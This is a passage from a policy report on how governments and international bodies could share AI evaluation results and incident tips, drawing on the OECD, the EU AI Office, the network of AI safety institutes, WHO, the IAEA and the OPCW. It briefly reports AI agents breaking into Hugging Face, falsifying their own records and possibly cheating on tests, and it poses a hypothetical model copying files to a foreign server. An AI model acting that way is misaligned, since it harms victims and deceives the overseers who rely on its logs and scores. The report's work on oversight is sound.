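This scheme gives too much weight to the release date and too little to the harm that keeping quiet can do. Suppose an institute learns three weeks before a model's release that the model can take over a common brand of office router. A two-sentence warning to the officials who can get the router fixed would reveal very little about how the developer built the model. A full transcript sent after release could teach someone the attack. Thurnherr's scheme would keep the short warning from the network but leave the transcript open to discussion.

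Institutes could fix this by classifying the finding separately from the method, and by considering what would happen to other countries if nobody told them. Thurnherr accepts that the categories are too broad and that the level of detail matters, and expects the scheme to need frequent revision, for example if institutes gain legal powers to demand information.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD runs the widest international scheme, a questionnaire on how companies manage risk, and publishes the answers. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. It collects very few test results.

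The first round produced 25 reports, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A simpler second version followed in May 2026, with separate questions for companies that build models and companies that use them. OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete it. By 19 November, the OECD had published 35 reports in 2026. The respondents included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea, but none was Chinese. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had promised reports that were not yet on the list.

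*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 submissions, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Thirteen submissions covered the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on the company's models. These problems were partly due to the wording of the questions, many of which asked whether an organisation did something but not how, or how well.

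Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and stating which parts an outsider has audited. Both would help, but the questionnaire would still be a poor channel for sensitive results because the OECD forbids companies to include confidential information and publishes every answer in full without checking it. The reports are more useful for finding out which companies have a testing programme.

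### Model reports in the EU

The EU's AI Office receives much more detail. Companies that sign the European Commission's code of practice must give the office a "model report" by the time they put a frontier model on the EU market. They explain in the report why they consider the model's risks acceptable, describe their evaluations and results, and attach any reports from outside evaluators. They also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see the kind of responses behind a score.

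The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible by others and to have both internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test) and external validity (the result holds outside the test).

Model reports would be very useful to other governments, but the AI Act binds officials to confidentiality, and the public gets a summary at most. The AI Office belongs to the same international network as the British and Japanese institutes, yet it has no standing arrangement for sending them what it learns from these reports. A one-page version without trade secrets would be a sensible addition to the code. The company could write it alongside the full report and approve it in advance for sharing with the network.

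### Joint tests by the institutes

The institutes' own network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the new name reflects a narrower focus on how to test. The United Kingdom is the network's coordinator for 2026.

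Members have run three joint testing exercises. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes that exercise. The third and largest, in July 2025, tested agents, and every member except the United States took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts.

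Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes tested two models as agents, giving them about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents behaved safely, and people checked their judgments. The better agent behaved safely in at most 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, the highest rates of safe behavior were about 99%, although the models and topics were different. The judging models disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages.

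Britain led the half on hacking. Institutes in Britain, Australia and the EU ran two openly available models on the same two sets of hacking tasks, starting from identical settings. Each institute then changed one thing at a time:

- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes.
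- More randomness in the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other.
- Faults in the test computers appeared in 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

The institutes used few models and few variations, so these numbers are only indicative. They mainly exchanged knowledge about testing. They hid the models' names, so no government could use the results to decide whether a particular product was safe. The network has worked mostly on what Thurnherr calls "no brainers".

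*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guide to good practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is similarly limited. It covers tests that a computer can grade, but leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and the interpretation of results. The recent break-ins all involved agents. The network's members plan to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

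### When two scores disagree

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 30 hacking tasks. At the first institute, the model solves 18 tasks (60%). The second allows more attempts at each task, and the model solves 24 (80%). A government that receives only the two scores might conclude that one institute made a mistake, or that the developer had secretly improved the model.

Chance could explain some of the gap, because 30 tasks are a small sample of all the hacking tasks the institutes might have chosen. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible scores on similar tasks, runs from about 42 to 75% for the first institute and from about 63 to 90% for the second. The ranges overlap, so the scores are not precise enough to show whether the gap reflects more than chance.

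The extra attempts could also explain the whole gap. Suppose the model always solves 12 of the tasks, solves another 12 half the time and never solves the remaining 6. With one attempt at each task, it solves an average of 12 plus 6, or 18. With two attempts, it solves three-quarters of the uncertain tasks on average, for a total of 21. With five attempts, the average is 23.6, close to the second institute's result, even though the model hasn't changed.

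Testing on 300 tasks would narrow the ranges to about 54–65% and 75–84%. That would show the gap was real, but the scores would still measure different things. The first institute measured how often the model succeeds on the first try, which matters if a failed attack alerts the victim. The second measured whether it succeeds at least once in several tries, which matters if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. The simplest solution is for both institutes to report both numbers.

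The network advises evaluators to always grade answers in the same way, but to be more flexible about how they prompt a model. Instructions that suit one company's model may work badly on another's, and a low score would then be poor evidence of what the second model can do.

### What has to accompany a score

The Canadian institute gives the fullest advice on reporting in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian industry ministry. Together with the network's guide, it suggests that a government or international body should not rely on a score unless it arrives with the following:

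- the purpose of the test and the ability it is supposed to measure;
- the exact version of the model and who was running it, since two hosting companies can offer the same model in forms that perform differently;
- the number of tasks, the attempts at each, and whether one success in several attempts counted;
- the tools, instructions and computing effort the model had;
- whether its safeguards were on, off or partly bypassed;
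- who or what graded the answers, and how often a person checked;
- a confidence interval;
- any sign that the model cheated or noticed that it was in a test;
- any financial or other relationship between the evaluator and the developer.

ExploitGym's scores would have been invalid if OpenAI's agents had succeeded in cheating. Evaluators can also inflate a score by accident if they keep improving their instructions to the model on the same questions they use for the final result. The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and keeping the rest unseen. With a set of 30 tasks, that would leave only six to nine for the final score, so serious tests need to be much larger.

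An evaluator can supply everything on this list without publishing the questions. The company Scale AI keeps the data for its DualChem test private because models that have seen a test in training do better on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale developed the test with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and about 30 frontier models answered roughly half of them correctly. The Canadian institute recommends describing how experts wrote and checked such questions, with invented examples where possible. How much to reveal, and to whom, depends on the confidentiality class.

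Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, which is a weakness. One remedy is for a second institute to run the same private test and compare results. The joint exercises have given members practice at this, though not with unreleased models.

### The dispute over Britain's access

In 2026 the US government became more interested in who received unreleased models. In June it asked OpenAI to initially limit GPT-5.6 to a few partners officials had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first such request before a launch.

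In September, Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete stressed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, Politico reported, according to Mint, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

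The American reason was security. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. This reasoning has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in common software is useful to attackers until those flaws are fixed, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

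The British government played down the effect on its institute but said that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Britain runs much of the same software as the United States and also needs time to fix it. Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses, according to NDTV Profit. If British defenders got the best models only at release, attackers could start looking for such weaknesses on the same day.

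The administration gave way in October, after Narayan lobbied for the change. Narayan credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. The change gave Britain preferential access but created no right for the other members of the network.

The American argument supports a short delay better than an open-ended one. Washington could promise to finish its review within a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and warn close partners at once about any flaw in software they also use. By November the American testing centre had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026), so partners would need to receive the findings directly.

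### Indonesia's flu samples

Governments have argued before about sharing material that can reveal a threat and also has commercial value. In early 2007 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed more people than in any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus to WHO's partner laboratories. The laboratories needed the samples to track changes in the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might be unable to afford.

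The refusal endangered everyone, since other countries could not tell whether the virus was getting better at infecting people. But the complaint was fair, and WHO's members spent four years negotiating an answer. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011, countries should promptly share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that want the samples sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic or reserving 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network also pay towards its costs each year.

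Countries that share samples therefore benefit, although WHO distributes the vaccine according to need, not in proportion to the samples each country sends. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver vaccine on time.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stricter exchange among AI developers. Only developers that contribute information about risks, incidents and safeguards would receive it from the others, and details of how they build their models would go only to governments. This suits companies, which all have results to offer, but the same rule among governments would leave out most of them, because they have no frontier developer, even though their hospitals and banks use the models. WHO's principle of need suits governments better.

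Such countries can still contribute. In the third joint exercise, Kenya and France wrote new tasks, and institutes in six countries translated material and checked the answers in their own languages. An American developer would find that hard to do well alone.

The main difference from flu is the balance of power. Indonesia had the virus and needed the vaccine, while foreign companies had the vaccine and needed the virus, so each side had a reason to bargain. American developers have both the unreleased models and most of the knowledge about them. Other governments have less to offer in return, and their best offer is probably skilled testing. An institute that finds a serious weakness before launch saves the developer from an embarrassing incident. In return for its help, the institute could require permission to share a short summary with the rest of the network. A small developer would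 probably agree, but OpenAI or Anthropic could refuse and rely on its own testers.

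## Checking reports against information from other sources

A receiving body that is allowed to read only official reports cannot tell why the party responsible for reporting has filed none. If a country with several frontier developers files no reports for a year, it may have had no incidents, its developers may have missed them, or an official may have held the reports back. The reports that do arrive can be wrong, and the body has no other information to check them against.

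WHO and the IAEA both relied largely on governments' own reports until a failure exposed the weakness of this approach. WHO's failure was over SARS, a lung disease that spread from southern China in 2003, and the IAEA's was over Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which inspectors had missed for years. Both organisations now use outside information, meaning information from anyone other than the party obliged to report, but neither can force a government to tell the truth.

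### What WHO does with an unofficial report

Articles 9 and 10 of the International Health Regulations set out the procedure.

1. WHO hears of an outbreak from someone other than the government concerned. The source can be anyone, such as a newspaper, a doctor or a charity. Other governments have a duty to help: if they find evidence of a risk abroad, such as an infected traveller, they must tell WHO within 24 hours "as far as practicable".
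2. WHO assesses the report using established epidemiological principles.
3. WHO tells the country where the outbreak is supposed to be happening and asks it to verify the report. It must try this before it takes any action.
4. The country has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to hand over whatever information it has.
5. WHO offers to help assess the danger, if necessary by supporting an assessment on the spot. The country can decline.
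6. If it declines and the risk is serious enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows, while taking the first country's views into account.

The 2024 amendments, as the World Health Organization circulated them, strengthened the last step by changing "may" to "should". Eleven countries, including the United States, rejected the amendments, most of them only because their parliaments had not yet approved the change.

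Article 9 of the International Health Regulations does little to protect sources. WHO must make the information it receives available to member countries, and it may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified", a phrase the article doesn't define. The article also doesn't protect a doctor whose employer identifies them as the source. An AI body would need to keep sources confidential by default, because many of its best informants would work for the companies they were reporting on.

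WHO often starts less formally. *Global public health intelligence*, an account of its working methods, says staff can question WHO's own country office, another UN agency or a local partner as well as the government. WHO has a presence in 147 countries, territories and areas, so it usually has someone nearby who knows the context. Depending on the answers, it registers the report as an event, drops it or keeps monitoring it. An AI body would have no such offices and would need to rely on contacts in the AI safety institutes.

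### How much WHO learns this way

WHO (2022) counted 5,013 confirmed events worldwide between 2001 and 2020. National governments were the first source for 34% of them, and WHO recorded itself as the source for the other 66%. The 66% figure overstates the role of unofficial reports because WHO's country offices in Africa pass on messages from the national contact points, which WHO counts as its own. The period also includes six years before the revised regulations took effect, and from 2007 to 2020 the governments' share averaged 43%.

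Figures from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, are easier to interpret. PAHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations* (2024), which covers July 2023 to March 2024, lists national contact points as the first source for 75 of 118 events (64%) and other national authorities as the first source for 19 more. In 2025, contact points officially reported 78 of 157 events, according to PAHO's *Protecting the Region through surveillance, preparedness, and rapid response*. So roughly a third to a half of events first reached PAHO by a route other than the one the treaty prescribes.

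Finding events worth verifying takes a lot of sifting. In 2023–24, software screened about 1.64 million articles for PAHO. Staff identified 1,590 potential signals, 22 of which were worth a request for verification. Worldwide, WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) lists 627,661 raw signals for one week of August 2026, of which 20 met the threshold for further assessment and 14 went on for operational attention. WHO verified two new events that week. Computers can do most of this work cheaply, and an AI body could expect the same of its own news monitoring, but people are still needed to assess the last 20 signals.

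Governments mostly answer when WHO asks about an event, though often late. In 2020 WHO sent requests about 42 events in the Americas. Governments replied about 26 of them within 24 hours, eight more within 48 hours and four later, and did not reply about the other four. European contact points answered 15 of 17 requests within a day. Both regions were probably at their most alert that year because of COVID-19. For eight earlier events that PAHO found through the media, verification took a median of 1.5 days and in one case 28 days, according to PAHO (2021).

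PAHO got answers to 19 of the 22 requests in 2023–24. The three unanswered requests all went to Venezuela, and PAHO published this in a table that lists every country by name. Naming countries in this way is a sanction that takes little effort, and an AI body could copy it. For the world as a whole, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) says only that delays in notification and verification continued in 2023. At the 2026 World Health Assembly, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health charities, asked for more information on requests that governments had not dealt with within 24 hours, and on the reasons.

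Outside information also helps only after somebody notices that something is wrong, and no procedure can remove that limit. Genetic evidence suggests that the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began by mid-March 2026, but nobody raised an alert until 5 May. The outbreak had killed more than 2,300 people by August.

### SARS and the first days of COVID-19

SARS began before Articles 9 and 10 existed. It was not on the old regulations' short list of diseases, so China had no duty under them to report it or to answer questions.

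| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | First known patient falls ill in Guangdong province | None yet |
| 27 November | A Canadian system that scans the news finds Chinese reports of a flu outbreak there | Unofficial |
| December | WHO asks China, which attributes the illness to influenza | Official |
| 10 February 2003 | WHO's Beijing office receives an email about a disease said to have killed over 100 people in a week | Unofficial |
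| 11 February | China reports 305 cases and 5 deaths | Official |
| 21 February | An infected doctor from Guangdong checks into a Hong Kong hotel, where other guests catch the virus and take it abroad | None yet |
| 12 March | WHO issues a global alert after hospital staff fall ill in Hanoi and Hong Kong | Hospitals abroad |
| 26 March | China raises Guangdong's count to 792 cases and 31 deaths by the end of February | Official |
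| 8 April | *Time* publishes a retired army surgeon's statement that one Beijing hospital has had 60 patients and 7 deaths; the health minister had given 12 cases and 3 deaths for the whole city | Unofficial |
| 20 April | China raises Beijing's count from 37 to over 300 and dismisses the minister and the mayor | Official |

SARS eventually infected about 8,000 people and killed 774. A 24-hour deadline would have made only a limited difference, because China answered the February email within a day. The answer was incomplete, and WHO had little to check it against until patients appeared in other countries. In Beijing, it took an insider, the surgeon Jiang Yanyong, to show that the official number was wrong. The February email greatly exaggerated the deaths, but there was a real outbreak to ask about.

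In May 2003 the World Health Assembly told WHO to take unofficial reports into account, and the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations made this part of international law. The COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan was the hardest test of the revised procedure. WHO's own chronology is the source for the dates when it learned of the outbreak and contacted Beijing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Notices from Wuhan's health authority to hospitals about unexplained pneumonia leak online |
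| 31 December | WHO finds a report on ProMED, an outbreak-reporting network; Wuhan announces 27 cases; health authorities in several countries contact WHO for details |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks the Chinese authorities for information |
| 2 January | WHO's representative in China writes to the National Health Commission |
| 3 January | China replies with details of 44 cases |
| 5 January | WHO informs all member countries and the public |
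| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |

The first useful reply took about two days instead of one. Even so, WHO warned other countries five days after it found the report, compared with 30 days between the email of February 2003 and the global alert. Faster internet news partly explains the difference, but the regulations also gave WHO clear grounds to ask for information and to publish.

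Other sources did not help the World Health Organization find out what Chinese laboratories knew about the new coronavirus. Several laboratories had sequenced much or all of the virus before its genome became public, but China's reply to the organization on 3 January 2020 mentioned none of this. An international AI body would be worse off, because a virus eventually reaches patients abroad whose doctors can study it, while a developer's logs may never leave the company.

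### How the IAEA came to use satellites and intelligence

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was still where it should be. In Iraq, they visited the Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had had no reason to enter.

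The agency already had the power to request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it couldn't use this power because it had no information about where to look.

In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. Then American satellite photographs showed what looked like two hidden stores for nuclear waste, one of them disguised with earth and trees. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect both places and showed the photographs to its governing board in a closed session.

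North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. The photographs never got the inspectors the access they had asked for, but they worked well as evidence because the agency could combine them with chemical results that no foreign government had supplied.

The Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997, made such checks routine. It is a voluntary supplement to a country's inspection agreement, and more than 140 countries have brought it into force. These countries declare much more than the agreement alone requires, including uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declarations with satellite images, trade data and other information. If something doesn't match, they can ask to visit at 24 hours'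 notice and take samples.

The protocol also protects the country under suspicion. The agency must give that country a chance to explain an inconsistency, normally before asking for access, and may not draw conclusions before giving it that chance. WHO's Article 9 has nearly the same rule. The two organisations work on very different subjects and arrived at this rule independently, which is a good reason for an AI body to adopt it.

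Intelligence from member states has caused the IAEA more trouble than satellite pictures. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents, reportedly from an Iranian laptop, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The countries that supplied such material limited what the agency could show Iran, and the agency complained that this made it harder to question Iran properly. By 2011 more than ten countries had contributed information, and the IAEA judged it credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. The intelligence was apparently right on the main point, but for a decade Iran could object, with some justification, that it had not seen the evidence.

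Intelligence services also choose when to share. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007. The United States gave the IAEA its information about the building in April 2008, when little was left to inspect.

The forged Niger papers show the danger of trusting information from other sources without checking it. They appeared to show that Iraq had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from Niger, and President George W. Bush referred to Iraqi attempts to buy African uranium in January 2003, citing British intelligence. The United States gave the IAEA copies on 4 February. Agency staff compared the form, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and found crude mistakes. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier. On 7 March the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council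 that the documents were not authentic.

The check took about a month and needed no secret sources. The US government had had the papers since the previous October. Earlier intelligence reports had seemed to confirm the deal, but American investigators later found that they were based on the same forgeries. The war still began on 20 March, which shows that an international body can expose bad evidence but can't make governments act on its findings.

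### Who could tell the body about an AI incident

Several groups outside a developer's management could have useful information, and they would see different parts of an incident.

| Source | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Damage to their own systems, with times and network addresses | Which model was responsible and why; near misses |
| Developers' staff | Internal warnings, near misses, decisions to continue a test | Work by other teams; legal or security reasons for a decision |
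| Independent evaluators | How a model behaves in their tests | Models and logs the developer withholds |
| Cloud providers | Computing use, network traffic, customer accounts | What a customer's model is doing or meant to do |
| Cybersecurity agencies | Similar intrusions at many victims | Failures that involve no intrusion; often whether a person or an AI was in control |
| Journalists | Accounts from several insiders and victims, leaked documents | Complete logs; anything nobody will discuss |
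| Incident databases | Patterns among public cases | Incidents nobody has published; technical causes |

Wei and Heim give some evidence that combining sources uncovers incidents and details that a single source would miss. In American aviation, one main system collects most reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% from other sources. A study of an emergency department found that patients, families and risk managers identified some incidents that the medical staff had not reported.

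Wei and Heim are less enthusiastic about independent incident databases. These often lack the information needed to learn from a case, and neither industry nor government has committed to them. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. An international body should read these databases for patterns, but an entry that summarises a news story adds no evidence beyond the story itself.

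Cloud providers could be a much more useful source. A provider might notice that a customer's agents were scanning other companies' servers, or that somebody was copying an unusually large file abroad. But providers promise their customers privacy, and the biggest ones have conflicts of interest. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own frontier models and have invested in other developers. Some developers also run their own data centres, which outside providers cannot monitor.

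Independent evaluators know what to look for and can often repeat a test. But their access depends on the developer's goodwill, as METR's did, and contracts may forbid them to pass on what they learn. Governments could void any contract clause that stops an evaluator from reporting a serious danger to the receiving body.

Employees are the only source on this list likely to know about a near miss that stayed inside a laboratory. A whistleblower is an employee or contractor who reports wrongdoing or danger without the employer's approval. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers on the staff of certain frontier developers, mainly staff responsible for managing the gravest risks, if they have reasonable cause to report a serious danger. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with suitable responsibilities. An engineer who wrote to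 an international body could not count on this protection. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential channel for insiders since November 2025, but it is a regional body.

Governments that want staff to report to the receiving body should therefore name it as a protected recipient in their laws. The body could then open separate channels for different kinds of staff. According to Wei and Heim, the US Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, including ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. For AI, the body would need to ask different questions of people who run evaluations, guard model weights or handle user complaints.

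### From a tip to a warning

The experience of WHO and the IAEA suggests a six-step procedure. As a hypothetical example, an engineer tells the international body that a model under test copied files to a server abroad and that managers decided not to report it.

When a tip from an engineer reaches an international body, an analyst records when it arrived, by what route, and whether the engineer saw the event or heard about it from a colleague. The analyst also asks who else has received the same information. Without this record, the body could later mistake a repeat of the same tip for independent confirmation.

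**Analysts can grade the source and the claim separately**, because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a dubious one can be right, as the SARS email was in reporting an outbreak. NATO forces use a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. "F" and "6" mean that the analyst cannot judge. The engineer has no record with the body and so starts at F. The claim might get a 3, "possibly true", because agents have done similar things before.

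**It helps to find a second source that does not depend on the first.** In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claims of this kind are true. A fairly good source supports 80 of the true claims and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 false ones, so a claim it supports is true 47% of the time (80 out of 170). If an equally good source checks those 170 independently, it supports 64 true claims and 9 false ones, and the figure rises to 88% (64 out of 73). If the second source only repeats the first, it supports all 170 and the figure stays at 47%. Reports based on the Niger forgeries could make a false claim look well supported in this way.

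In the engineer's case, the best second source would be the company that hosts the foreign server. Its logs would show whether the files arrived, and its staff would not have heard the engineer's account.

The body should put the claim to the company and its government and set a deadline for their replies. WHO gives governments 24 hours to acknowledge a request and send the available facts. This is a reasonable starting point, since most governments in the Americas and Europe met that deadline in 2020. A full answer about an AI incident would take longer, perhaps a week. The body should also ask the company to preserve its logs immediately, a step WHO doesn't need when it checks reports about a virus.

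An honest company may at first wrongly deny that its systems were involved in an incident. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face when it first contacted Hugging Face about it. The body should therefore ask which systems the company checked and treat an early denial as provisional.

The body should record whether each request was answered and, if so, when the reply came, what it covered and whether later evidence contradicted it. After a few years, these records would show which companies and governments answer promptly and which give inaccurate answers. The body could publish how many of its requests each country had answered, as PAHO does, without describing any incident.

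**Decide whether to alert others.** The decision depends on the evidence and on what delay would cost.

| Evidence | Harm could spread within days | Less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, or confirmed by independent sources | Alert all countries | Include it in the next regular summary |
| Plausible, but from one source | Warn the countries at risk in confidence and mark the warning as unverified | Keep investigating |
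| Doubtful | Press the company for an answer; send no alert | File it and watch for similar reports |

The middle row is the difficult one. WHO must try to get verification before it acts, and an AI body should too, but an AI agent can do in an hour what a virus does in weeks. If the company has not replied within 24 hours and the danger is still growing, the body is justified in sending a confidential warning. The warning should contain only what recipients need to protect themselves, such as the software flaw involved, and leave out who is to blame. A false warning would waste an evening of some engineers' time, while a false accusation could do lasting damage to a company or start a diplomatic quarrel.

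### Planted evidence, intelligence services and exposed staff

A rival company or state could give the international body false information. This is a more serious problem for AI than it was for uranium. The IAEA could compare the forged letters about Iraq buying uranium from Niger with genuine ones and find mistakes. Anyone can now generate a convincing transcript of a model misbehaving, and a fake log may contain no such mistakes. Some of OpenAI's agents also learned to falsify their own records.

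An international body should give little weight to a document on its own and look for supporting evidence held by somebody else. A forger who invents an attack on a hospital would also have to alter the hospital's records and probably its internet provider's. The rule that the accused party must have a chance to reply also helps, because a company may be able to show that the model in a forged transcript was not running that day. These checks won't catch every forgery, but they make one much less likely to lead to a public accusation. A body that ignored outside information would be even easier to deceive, because a government could leave things out of its reports.

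An international body would find it hard to avoid depending on a few intelligence services. American and Chinese agencies probably know more than anyone else about each other's developers, and each has reason to report the other country's failures and keep quiet about its own. The IAEA became less dependent on intelligence services when companies began selling good satellite images. No equivalent source exists for AI, although victims' logs and independent tests come closest.

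Iran's complaint suggests a workable rule. A government may keep its methods and agents secret, but the body must be free to put the substance of the allegation to the accused. If the government won't allow that, analysts can use the tip to decide where to look and what to ask, but must leave it out of any finding. Some intelligence services would share less under this rule, but that seems acceptable because the body would otherwise have to defend conclusions without being able to show the evidence. The body should also state how many of its leads came from governments and how many from other sources, so that members can see if the balance changes.

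Insiders face the greatest risk. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the ophthalmologist Li Wenliang on 3 January 2020 for warning colleagues about the new disease in an online chat. AI staff in most countries have less to fear from the police, but they can lose their jobs, their shares in the company and sometimes their visas. Anonymity may not protect them. If only six people attended the meeting where managers decided not to report a failed test, asking the company about that meeting reveals that one of the six talked.

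The body can lower the risk of exposing an informant by being careful about how it questions the developer. It should never forward the original message, and it can ask every frontier developer the same question, such as whether any model has copied files to an outside server in the past three months. It can also wait until a cloud provider or a victim has reported the same fact, and then base its question on that report. When neither is possible, the informant should decide whether the body asks, unless lives are in immediate danger. The body will lose some good leads this way, but it would lose more if employees learned that talking to it had ended someone's career.

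## Protecting the data that is reported

A body that collected incident reports, evaluation results and tips would hold information that spies, criminals and competitors want. If that information leaked, governments and companies would stop sending it. The simplest protection is to collect less, because most reports are useful without their most dangerous details.

| Information | Whom a leak would hurt | What the body usually needs |
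|---|---|---|
| Unpatched software flaws | Everyone who uses the software | The product's name and how to reduce the danger |
| Results of biological or cyber tests | Victims of anyone who learns which model to misuse, and how | The finding and the test conditions, without working instructions |
| Trade secrets | The developer | An explanation of which safeguard failed |
| Users' conversations | Users, who may have discussed an illness or a crime | Short extracts without identifying details |
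| Names of sources | The source | A code number, with the name in a separate file that one officer controls |

Developers should never send model weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the receiving body has no use for them. If investigators want to repeat a test, the developer can let them use the model on the developer's own computers. Developers should also remove passwords from any logs they send.

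### The OPCW's rules

The OPCW has the most developed system for protecting reported data. Its inspectors visit commercial plants and can learn how a company makes its products, so the chemical weapons treaty includes an *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under the annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs. The country that supplies information decides whether it is confidential. The director-general can also make information confidential if disclosing it could damage a country or the working of the treaty.

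OPCW (2017), the organisation's detailed policy, defines three classes. The last column of the table suggests AI equivalents.

| Class | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples at the OPCW | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the interests of the treaty, a country, a company or a person | Routine correspondence; general reports on inspections | Counts of minor failures |
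| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports; unpublished details of production | A report on a contained incident |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Chemical samples; site plans; customer lists | An unpatched flaw; transcripts of biological tests |

If an inspector learns something sensitive that has no label, it counts as Highly Protected until the country decides otherwise.

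A document's class determines how carefully staff must handle it, but not who may see it. All members receive each other's annual declarations, whatever the class, because they need them to judge whether others are obeying the treaty. An AI body should make the same distinction, because a warning about an unpatched flaw belongs in the highest class, yet every national contact point may need it.

OPCW staff of any rank can see confidential information only if they need it for a specific task, and for Highly Protected material a manager must give written permission each time. The organisation records each access and audits the computer logs. It also gives a country at least 30 days' notice before a new employee can see that country's information. A 30-day wait would be far too slow during an AI incident, so governments would have to approve a list of analysts in advance.

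Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the following five years. The annex also forbids them from disclosing confidential information after they leave, and it sets no end date for this ban.

The OPCW's director-general must investigate when there are sufficient signs of a confidentiality breach or when a member country alleges one. The investigation produces a full report for those directly involved and a version without confidential details, which any member country can request. The director-general can censure former employees, bar them from working at the OPCW again or take away financial entitlements. After a serious breach, the director-general can also lift an employee's legal immunity so that a national court can hear the case. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. AI developers may want better terms, since a leaked training method could cost them far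 more than any fine on an employee would recover.

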